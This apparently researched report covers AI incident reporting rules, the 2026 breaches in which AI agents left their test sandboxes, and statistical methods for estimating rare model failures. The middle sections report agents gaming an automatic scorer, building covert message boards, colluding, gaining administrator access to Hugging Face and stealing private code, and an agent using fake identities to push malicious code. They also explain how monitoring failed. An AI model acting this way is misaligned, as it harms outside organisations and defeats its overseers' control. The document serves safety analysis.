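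Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, while general-purpose models have separate rules. 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025) lists death, serious harm to health and significant disruption of critical infrastructure among these incidents, so harmless near misses don't count. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* gave August 2026 as the starting date. But the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

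The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission starting a year later, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or in some other way. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the Code calls for a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives a limit of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. An agent's break-in at another company could therefore be reportable under the Code even if nobody was injured, but an escape that a monitor stopped before the agent reached an outside system probably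 would not be.

| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in October 2026 | in force | starts January 2027 | in use, voluntary |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Harmless near misses | only some cases of deception | only some cases of deception | generally excluded, but a serious cybersecurity breach may count |

### Disclosure delays

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later.

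A delay like this includes the time taken to discover an event and the time taken to report it, and legal deadlines limit only the second. A developer that took 70 days to discover an event and another 14 to report it would meet California's 15-day deadline 84 days after the event. The law might not apply to such a case, because opening files does not by itself injure anyone. Where California's and New York's laws do apply, the developer normally reports to a state office and has no general duty under them to tell the organisation whose system the agent entered.

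Reporting delays also distort trends. Suppose ten near misses occur every month and each becomes public 84 days later. A researcher who counted them on 30 September would find ten for June, two or three for July and none for August or September. Near misses would appear to be becoming less common, although the rate had not changed. Researchers can correct for this if they know how long reports usually take, but they can learn that only from events already disclosed. Those events exclude the slowest disclosures, so the estimated delay will be too short.

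The delay can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. If new laws cut the average delay from three months to two weeks, several months' worth of events would become public at almost the same time, and the monthly count would jump.

### Estimating how many events nobody reported

Analysts can sometimes estimate what share of events people report. In a longer version of their review, Wei and Heim (2025) cite a study that estimated that 91% of aircraft collisions with birds and other animals reached the FAA's systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. AI near misses are probably harder to count, because an AI agent may leave no obvious trace, while a collision often leaves a mark on the aircraft.

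An analyst with two incomplete lists of the same kind of event can use capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations. An ecologist catches, marks and releases some fish, then later checks how many fish in a second catch have marks. For incidents, appearing on the first list takes the place of the mark.

Suppose list A has 40 near misses, list B has 30, and 10 appear on both. List B contains 10 of the 40 events on list A, or 25%. If list B is equally likely to include an event whether or not list A has it, then B should also contain about 25% of all events. Its 30 events therefore imply a total of 120:

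**estimated total = events on A × events on B ÷ events on both = 40 × 30 ÷ 10 = 120**

The two lists together contain 60 different events, so the estimate implies that another 60 are on neither list. The estimate is imprecise because only 10 events appear on both lists. An approximate 95% range for the total is 70 to 160.

The method fails when the editors of one list copy events from the other. Suppose the editors of list B add 20 events from list A. List B now has 50 events, 30 of them shared, and the estimate falls to 40 × 50 ÷ 30, or about 67. The number of unreported events appears to have dropped from 60 to 7, although nobody has discovered any new events. If they copied everything on A, the estimate would be 60 and no events would appear to be unreported.

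Even without direct copying, two lists can also overlap too much, for example because both editors read the same newspapers, and the estimate will then be too low. Events that never leave a developer's internal logs can't appear on either list, even if the searches are independent, so the formula leaves them out of its total. If one list covers only English-language sources and the other only Chinese ones, they will share few events and the estimate will be too high.

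This method works poorly on AI incident collections because several draw on one another. MIT's tracker reclassifies entries from the AI Incident Database, and Kumar and colleagues searched existing databases to build their registry of agent incidents. Comparing developers' own reports with complaints from affected organisations would be more informative, if each side had found its events independently. The EU's Code of Practice makes that independence harder to achieve because, as the Future of Life Institute notes, it requires companies to monitor media reports and incident databases. This monitoring should help companies detect more events, but it also makes their lists depend on public ones.

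The analyst also has to recognise when two reports describe the same event. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028. Both will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, and the individual incident reports are exempt from public-records laws, so outside researchers generally won't be able to match the incidents with those on other lists. State officials who hold the original reports could match them.

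## The 2026 breaches by AI agents, read as near misses

In 2026, AI agents from several developers got out of their test environments and into the computer systems of outside organisations. These breaches are unusually well documented for AI near misses, because some developers published long accounts and one let outside investigators read its agents' records. The accounts describe no injuries and no damage near the $1 billion threshold in California's law.

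### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the production systems that run Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the breach in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises and gave a separate account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

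The agents were taking a test of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work, to find out the most its models could do. It ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. But many of the tasks were impossible, and no model has ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found an internal software service that connected their sandboxes and used it as a message board.

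About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They gained administrator-level access to one group of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

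OpenAI and Hugging Face had several chances to stop them:

| Date | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | Similar activity continued in June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue | Agents kept control of the internal service |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found the compromise, rebuilt the service and closed the known route | Agents were back on the internet by 8 July |
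| 12 July | Most of the agents stopped at once, for unknown reasons | The attack shrank |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off access | The attack on Hugging Face ended |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected agents inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began to shut the tests down |

OpenAI's monitoring detected the agents before the breach, but the response failed because the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realize that the agents were working together. An event tree for this case therefore needs separate steps for detecting the agents and for stopping them.

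Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, when the two companies compared stolen credentials.

Nobody has publicly explained why so many agents stopped early on 12 July, more than a day before the attack ended. They included all eleven leading coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed the runs. A safeguard worked if a monitor or an employee did this on purpose, but OpenAI and Hugging Face were lucky if the cause was a server restart or an expired time limit.

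### The Anthropic, Google, Meta and Medicare cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It found six in which its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

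In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a software package that ran on 15 real systems belonging to people with no connection to the test. The model had reasoned that publishing it would be an actual attack if the internet was real, then decided the environment was staged and went ahead. No barrier caught any of the three breaches at the time, and Anthropic found them only by searching old records.

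Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Few AI incident counts have a known denominator. This one does, but it may be the wrong one, because a model can only breach an outside system if its sandbox has a way out. If, for example, only 1,000 of the runs had an open connection, the rate among those would be one in 167.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) compares the remaining cases most fully. Google's Gemini intruded into outside systems three times in May, each time stopping after identifying the target as real. Meta's Muse Spark had a similar incident in July, but it is unclear whether that model stopped by itself. In both cases, the test environment had an open route to the internet and the test target matched a real system.

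Irregular, an outside evaluator, was running the tests that both models were taking, as well as the test in one of the three Anthropic breaches, which involved a Claude model. The three developers' cases therefore probably share a cause in how Irregular set up its tests. An analyst who counted them as three independent pieces of evidence about AI models would overstate the evidence.

The Medicare case is the least clear. OpenAI detected on 11 August that its agent had visited the Australian portal in June, and the case became public on 24 September. Bouke could not determine whether the agent's task was possible, whether the agent tried to stop or whether other agents took part. The Record, a news site, reported growing doubts about whether the agent had hacked the portal.

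### Twenty-two incidents compared

Bouke collected incidents from January 2025 to 26 September 2026 in which an AI agent, acting through software tools, did or attempted something outside the scope its operator had approved. Each incident needed a primary source, such as a report by the developer, an evaluator or a regulator, and not just press articles.

Twenty-two incidents met the rule. Only one, in which an agent deleted a company's production database, came from ordinary deployment. The others came from evaluations, internal tests and training. The collection is therefore much more informative about developers' own test set-ups than about the agents their customers use. It also over-represents developers that publish reports.

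In six incidents, the agent could not have completed its task within the permitted scope. In 13, the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help. Seven involved several agents, and each time they improvised a shared channel that nobody had intended them to have. In 19, an environment that should have been closed had a route to the internet.

Bouke calculates from OpenAI's figures that the agents in the Hugging Face case were about 47 times as likely to discuss a task on the message board if no model had ever solved it.

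Bouke's model helps explain why. On each attempt, an agent may complete its task, stop safely, escape its permitted scope or try again. If the task is impossible, only the last three remain. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of escaping on each attempt. The table shows its total chance of escape both if it never stops and if it has a 0.9% chance of stopping safely on each attempt.

| | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
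|---|---|---|
| Never gives up | 9.5% | 63% |
| May stop | 6.3% | 10% |

With unlimited attempts, the agent that never gives up is certain to escape, while the other agent has a 10% chance. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by giving agents a way to report that a task is impossible, but the reporting method has to work. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon a task, a configuration error made the command fail, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

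The count of six impossible tasks is uncertain. A second coder independently read the same sources, and the two coders agreed in only 55% of incidents on whether the task was possible. In most disagreements, one coder inferred an answer and the other recorded it as unknown. The final coding lists nine incidents as unknown.

Most reports also leave out what an analyst would need to separate a reckless agent from a leaky sandbox. The chance of an escape on each attempt is the product of two probabilities:

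**P(escape) = P(agent tries to leave its scope) × P(environment lets it through)**

An agent that tries to escape 10% of the time from a sandbox that fails 1% of the time has the same 0.1% chance of escape as an agent that tries 0.1% of the time in a sandbox that always fails. The developer should mainly retrain the agent in the first case and mainly fix the sandbox in the second. The incident reports do not give the number of attempts or how many the sandbox blocked. Only one of the 22 reports indicates whether the agent had any mechanism for stopping.

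### The warning levels

IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale for incidents like these, adapted from the way intelligence agencies watch for emerging threats. It uses seven indicators, including deception, manipulation, scheming and unauthorised resource acquisition, which means obtaining access or other resources beyond what the operator allowed. Five warning levels follow a baseline of normal operation:

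| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no indicators observed |
| 1 | Indicators appear only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern across different deployments or uses |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
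| 5 | Control has fundamentally failed and is causing harm at scale, with few ways to contain it |

IST assessed the Hugging Face breach, the three Anthropic breaches and an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. In the UK case, an agent used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer noticed and refused. IST placed them all at level 2 because the agents affected real production systems and the cases pointed to the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

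One could also argue for a higher level. IST itself found unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation in the UK case, and having three indicators in one case is one of the conditions for level 4. The UK case therefore belongs at level 4 if meeting one condition is enough, but not if all are required, because the incidents were not widespread.

The scale may help governments and companies agree on when to act. But an analyst cannot use the scale's levels in an event tree, because they do not give the probability that a level 2 incident will become a level 5 one.

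### The Hugging Face breach as a precursor

To score the breach in the way the nuclear program scores its precursors, an analyst must first choose a pathway. This one ends at California's threshold for a catastrophe, through a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight:

| Step | In July 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Agents leave their sandboxes and reach the internet | Occurred |
| 2. The developer does not stop them in time | Occurred |
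| 3. They gain administrator-level access to an outside organisation's live systems | Occurred |
| 4. They spread to systems on which many organisations or essential services depend | Did not occur |
| 5. They disable or corrupt those systems, on purpose or by accident | Did not occur |
| 6. The damage passes the threshold before anyone contains it | Did not occur |

The agents did take a small step toward the fourth stage by proposing a change to Hugging Face's private code. The change could in principle have affected the site's users, but it never went into the live product.

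The breach should count as one event, although 700 agents took part. Most joined after another agent announced a successful method on the message board. Of 533 agents already on the board, more than 90% joined. Their decisions were not independent, so the breach does not provide 700 separate trials of whether an agent will attack. The analyst also should not score the June compromise of OpenAI's internal service as a second precursor on the same pathway, because that would count the same possible catastrophe twice.

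Suppose breaches like this one occur once a year. The expected frequency of catastrophe is then the probability of steps 4 to 6 together, given the first three:

| Probability of the remaining steps | Expected frequency | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | once in 100 years | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | once in 1,000 years | 1% |
| 0.001% | once in 100,000 years | 0.01% |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 1,000. An analyst who gives each of the three unobserved steps a probability of about 22% gets an estimate of 1%, while one who gives each about 2.2% gets 0.001%. Neither set of judgements is obviously unreasonable, and the record of the breach cannot rule out either estimate.

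The assumption of one breach a year is also weak. With one event observed in one year, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.025 to 5.6 a year. Even if the analyst knew that the remaining probability was 1%, the expected frequency could be anything from once in 18 years to once in 4,000 years.

Adding the other seven cases, in which models from Anthropic, Google and Meta reached outside systems, may change the result very little. If each of the seven had a 0.01% chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 1% for the Hugging Face breach, they would raise the total from 1% to 1.07%. The number of near misses would rise from one to eight, but the estimate would still depend almost entirely on how dangerous the Hugging Face breach was.

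### How close it came

OpenAI describes the breach as an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages between agents. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. On this view, the breach was a failure of a special test set-up and provides little evidence about the agents that customers use.

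The agents' motives also support a milder reading. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the joint investigation, reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Most of their efforts to hide what they were doing were aimed at the automatic scorer.

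Others consider the breach much more serious. Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on her blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. A United Nations scientific panel treated it as an early warning of loss of human control. IST points out that Hugging Face was an unusual target because it is an AI company that uses AI to defend itself. An organisation with weaker defences could have suffered more damage.

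The two sides disagree mainly about steps 4 to 6. The agents' narrow goal makes deliberate destruction less likely, but it does not rule out accidental damage. The outage at OpenAI on 4 July happened because the agents overloaded the internal service, and there is no sign that any agent was trying to cause it. If agents overloaded a hospital's systems in the same way, patients could be harmed even if no agent intended it.

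A hundredfold improvement is substantial, but it applies to the chance per run, and customers may run far more agents than OpenAI's testers do. OpenAI also calls the experiments preliminary, and it designed them after learning what had gone wrong, so they are weak evidence of how well the safeguards would handle a different failure.

Several kinds of evidence could narrow the disagreement. Records of why the agents stopped on 12 July would show whether a barrier held. Logs of blocked attempts would show how often the agents tried to go further. Researchers could also recreate the breach in a sealed copy of the internet and give the agents a chance to cause serious damage. The probability assigned to step 5 should be lower if the agents consistently stopped at that point, as Gemini did when it recognised a real target, and much higher if they continued because the damage helped them complete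 their task.

According to The Decoder, METR considers this kind of question part of a full investigation, which could take weeks or months. The July investigation did not cover it, and the agreed scope also excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were effective. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they took care not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators. They stand by their conclusions, but a regulator with its own legal powers would not have to worry about discouraging invitations.

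### How repairs change the rate

After the breach, OpenAI shut down the research model and removed the internal service the agents had used. It also strengthened isolation and widened its monitoring of the agents' reasoning. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

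If these repairs work, the rate estimated from the breach no longer applies. Suppose breaches occurred once a year before the repairs, and the repairs prevent 90% of them. The new rate is one every ten years. But if OpenAI then runs five times as many agents, the rate rises to one every two years. The breach provides no direct evidence for either the 90% or the fivefold growth.

OpenAI's first repair shows why an analyst should not assume that such measures succeed. On 5 and 6 July, responders closed the route that agents had used and erased their messages. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another flaw and built another message board. OpenAI had trained some of these agents while the earlier message board existed, and they kept what they had learned in training after the messages were erased.

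One breach can also make the next more likely. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found access keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. An event tree that treats the two episodes as independent would leave out this connection.

The absence of breaches after a repair is slow to show that the repair worked. If the repairs had done nothing and breaches still happened once a year on average, there would be a 37% chance of a year without one. It would take three years without a breach to reduce that chance to 5%, and by then the developers would be using different models. Tracking a more frequent step that comes before a breach can provide evidence sooner. If agents used to reach the internet without permission once a month, three months without a case would be as strong evidence as three years without a breach, provided that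 the monitoring would have caught any case.

Even then, the evidence would apply only to the developer that made the repairs, and perhaps only to its current models. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

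## Estimating rare model failures by sampling

Researchers who run a controlled test know how many runs went well, but incident counts seldom include this number. Many safety tests end without a failure, and this result sets an upper limit on the failure rate.

Suppose a model fails with the same probability p in every trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

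**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n**

The 3/n approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of tests with n trials would produce no failures. A developer who wants a 95% upper bound of one in a million therefore needs about three million trials without a failure.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion queries a day |
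|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Most safety tests belong near the top of this table. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical test set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day.

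One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer in the example would need 4.7 million trials to make the same claim.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent and that testers recognise every failure. A thousand agents that copy one another's methods, as in the Hugging Face breach, provide far less evidence than a thousand independent trials. If the testers' grading software misses half of the failures, the bound on the true rate doubles to 6/n.

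### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers had this argument about aircraft software in the early 1990s. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems that must not fail more than about once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. With 1,000 copies running in parallel, the test would still take more than 300 years.

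They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and an analyst multiplies the versions' failure rates. This works only if the versions fail independently, and proving independence would take as much testing as the shortcut saves.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an analyst has no prior opinion and a system has run for some period without failing, the chance that it will run for another period of the same length without failing is only about even. The same is true of discrete trials, such as queries to a model. With a uniform Beta prior on the failure probability, the chance of no failures in the next m trials after n trials without a failure is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). After 1,000 queries without a failure, the chance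 of no failures is about 50% for the next 1,000 queries and 0.1% for the next million.

Bayesians reply that analysts usually have other evidence and can combine it with the test. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a filter makes a certain output impossible, and thinks that if the filter is flawed, the model would produce that output once in 1,000 trials. After 10,000 trials without that output, the chance that the flaw exists falls from 10% to about five in a million. But if the flaw would produce the output only once in a million trials, the same test lowers the chance from 10% to 9.9%. Nearly all of the analyst's confidence then comes from the reasons for trusting the filter. Littlewood and Strigini considered evidence of this kind, such as good development methods and the record of similar products, and thought it too weak to support claims far beyond what testing could show.

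Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because three million short questions are affordable. Three million one-hour agent tasks would take about 340 years of running time, though a developer could divide that among thousands of agents. A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so researchers can measure how likely a bad answer was even when the model gave a good one.

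### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, built a forecasting method on this idea. It uses the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer to one fixed query shows the unwanted behaviour. If 3 of 1,000 sampled answers show it, the estimated elicitation probability is 0.3%, and a test that sampled only one answer would almost certainly miss the behaviour.

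Next, they rank the test queries by elicitation probability. In a deployment with n queries, the riskiest query's elicitation probability will be roughly the level that only one query in n exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries can show the level that one in 1,000 exceeds, but the level that one in 100,000 exceeds must be extrapolated.

For this they use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, and apply it in three steps:

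1. Convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. If the Gumbel assumption holds, the points lie near a straight line, which they fit by least squares.
3. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as one in 100,000, and convert the score there back to a probability.

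In practice, the straight line means that the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, it shrinks by a quarter:

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | As a power of ten | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | −4 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | −3 | test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 180 | −2.25 | forecast |
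| 100,000 | about 1 in 49 | −1.69 | forecast |

The same line can also be used to forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%, and the chance of at least one bad answer when every query gets a single reply. That chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and it can be high even if no query is very risky. With 10,000 queries at 0.05% each, it is over 99%.

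### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested whether they could forecast misuse. They chose 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological topics and had a language model write 100,000 queries for each, designed to draw out harmful information. They then made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. They simulated up to 500,000 queries to assess the chance of at least one bad answer. The largest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude.

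For comparison, they fitted a log-normal curve to all the test queries, not only the riskiest. The table gives their average errors as factors, converted from the logarithmic scale they used.

| Misuse forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
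| Chance of at least one bad answer | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |

The extreme-value method is clearly better, but its average error of 47 is still large. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Larger tests gave better forecasts, and those made for 90,000 queries from a test of 900 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. The extreme-value method gave underestimates in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

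For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence containing the harmful information, or a keyword within it, rather than sampling whole answers. This calculation takes a single pass through the model. The model could give the same information in many other words, so the probability of one sentence understates the risk. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the keyword. In three cases out of four, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

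Jones and colleagues also tested for misaligned actions, using two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights to an outside location. They generated 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer had an average error of only 0.05, but their forecasts of the share of system prompts that would make the model choose it were off by a factor of about 11. They caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behaviour on open-ended tasks.

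They suggest that the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. Small errors in the slope would greatly change the estimate at that range, even though the extra distance looks short on their logarithmic graph. In the invented example, the logarithm shrinks by 25% with each tenfold increase in queries, and a query with an elicitation probability above 50% should appear about once in 100 billion queries. A slope fitted to ten points can easily be wrong by five percentage points. If the logarithm shrank by 30%, the figure would be once in 3 billion, and at 20% it would be once in 20 trillion.

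### Sampling from an unsafe copy

If a query has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, measuring that elicitation probability by repeating the query takes tens of thousands of samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer.

They began by repeatedly asking 313 harmful questions without a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's safety training. For each of five openly available models, they compared the single most likely answer with 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

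| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one attempt | Questions with at least one, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 looks only slightly safer than Llama-3.1-8B after one attempt but much safer after 10,000, so a test with one answer per question would miss most of the difference.

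To save on samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by altering its internal activity in a direction associated with refusing requests. They sample answers from the copy, which misbehaves often, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it:

**estimated probability = average of [P(answer | original) ÷ P(answer | copy)], counting harmless answers as zero**

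Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and the original is 2,000 times less likely than the copy to give each of them. The original's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer is then 100 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original would most likely include no harmful ones.

The copy must stay fairly close to the original. If the original gives a kind of harmful answer that the copy almost never gives, a sample will probably contain none of them and the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the two models, or by letting the original take over after the copy has written the first few words. They choose the settings using a tenth of the questions.

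Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They found the same for two other faults, flattering the user and inventing facts, on 20 ordinary questions each. But the comparison leaves out every question for which 10,000 ordinary samples produced no harmful answer, and by the 3/n rule such a question could have a true rate of up to 0.03%. The smallest estimates, such as a five in a trillion chance that Phi-4 gives a harmful answer to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, therefore have no independent check.

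The researchers also had another model, Grok-3, reword that question without trying to trick Phi-4. The most dangerous of 25 versions had an estimated rate of 0.15%. For a question about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised Phi-4's rate from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to what users will get when they ask the same thing in their own words.

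### The test on 7,725 paraphrases

The rewordings gave Angell and colleagues a way to test forecasts for new queries. They had 25 versions of each of 309 questions, 7,725 in total, and randomly assigned 30% to an evaluation set and 70% to a simulated deployment. From the evaluation set they took the share of queries with a harm probability at or below a threshold τ, written F(τ). The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold is then:

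**1 − F(τ)^n**

For example, if 1% of evaluation queries exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries will exceed it is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Angell and colleagues report that these predictions closely followed the results in the simulated deployment. They show the agreement in a graph but give no average error, so their results can't be compared numerically with those of Jones and colleagues.

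This was an easier test. The deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, while the earlier forecasts covered factors of up to about 1,000. The researchers also seem to have assigned paraphrases to the two sets individually. If so, nearly every question had versions in both sets, and the test included no new kinds of request. Because the researchers used the observed shares directly, without fitting an extreme-value curve, the method cannot predict anything worse than the worst query already measured. For any threshold above that query's value, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast risk is zero, however large n is.

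Angell and colleagues point out that the two methods could work together. Importance sampling could estimate elicitation probabilities for whole answers with little compute, and the extreme-value fit could extrapolate from them. For now, importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, so outside researchers cannot use it on most leading commercial models. The experiments also covered only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering.

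### Estimating failure without a failing input

All of these methods need at least some queries with a measurable chance of a bad answer. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, proposes instead to use a network's structure to calculate the probability of a catastrophic output, even when nobody can find an input that would produce one.

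Suppose a model's output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active at once, and each is active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is too small to measure by sampling. If the features tend to occur together, the probability could be much higher, and the analyst would have to study the network to find the connection.

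A more systematic version works through the network layer by layer. The analyst starts with a probability distribution over possible inputs, approximates the distribution this produces in the first layer, uses that result to approximate the distribution in the second, and continues to the output. An automatic detector, added as a final layer, classifies each output as catastrophic or not. The estimate is the probability that the final distribution assigns to "catastrophic".

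The centre itself considers the layer-by-layer version fundamentally flawed. For example, one layer might compute a complicated yes-or-no answer, and the next might compute it again and check that the two answers agree. They always agree, but a method that keeps no record of how the first answer arose treats them as separate coin tosses and puts the chance of agreement at 50%. An event tree that overlooks a common cause contains the same error. The centre also does not yet know how to build a detector that would catch every kind of catastrophic action.

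Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran an early experiment on small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with one, two or four layers. The rare event was a harmless one, in which the model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) was one particular token. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that extrapolated from the network's internal activity did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the token.

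Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found faults in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input, so its estimate was exactly zero. The leading internal method tended to overestimate probabilities because it treats parts of the network's activity as independent when they are not. Wu and Hilton's evaluation also adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application.

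Parulekar and Liu's method splits the rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as an event tree does. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a 10% chance given the one before. The method was more accurate than the older internal method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal on the two-layer model when overestimates and underestimates count equally. When underestimates are penalized much more heavily, the older method can score better because it tends to overestimate.

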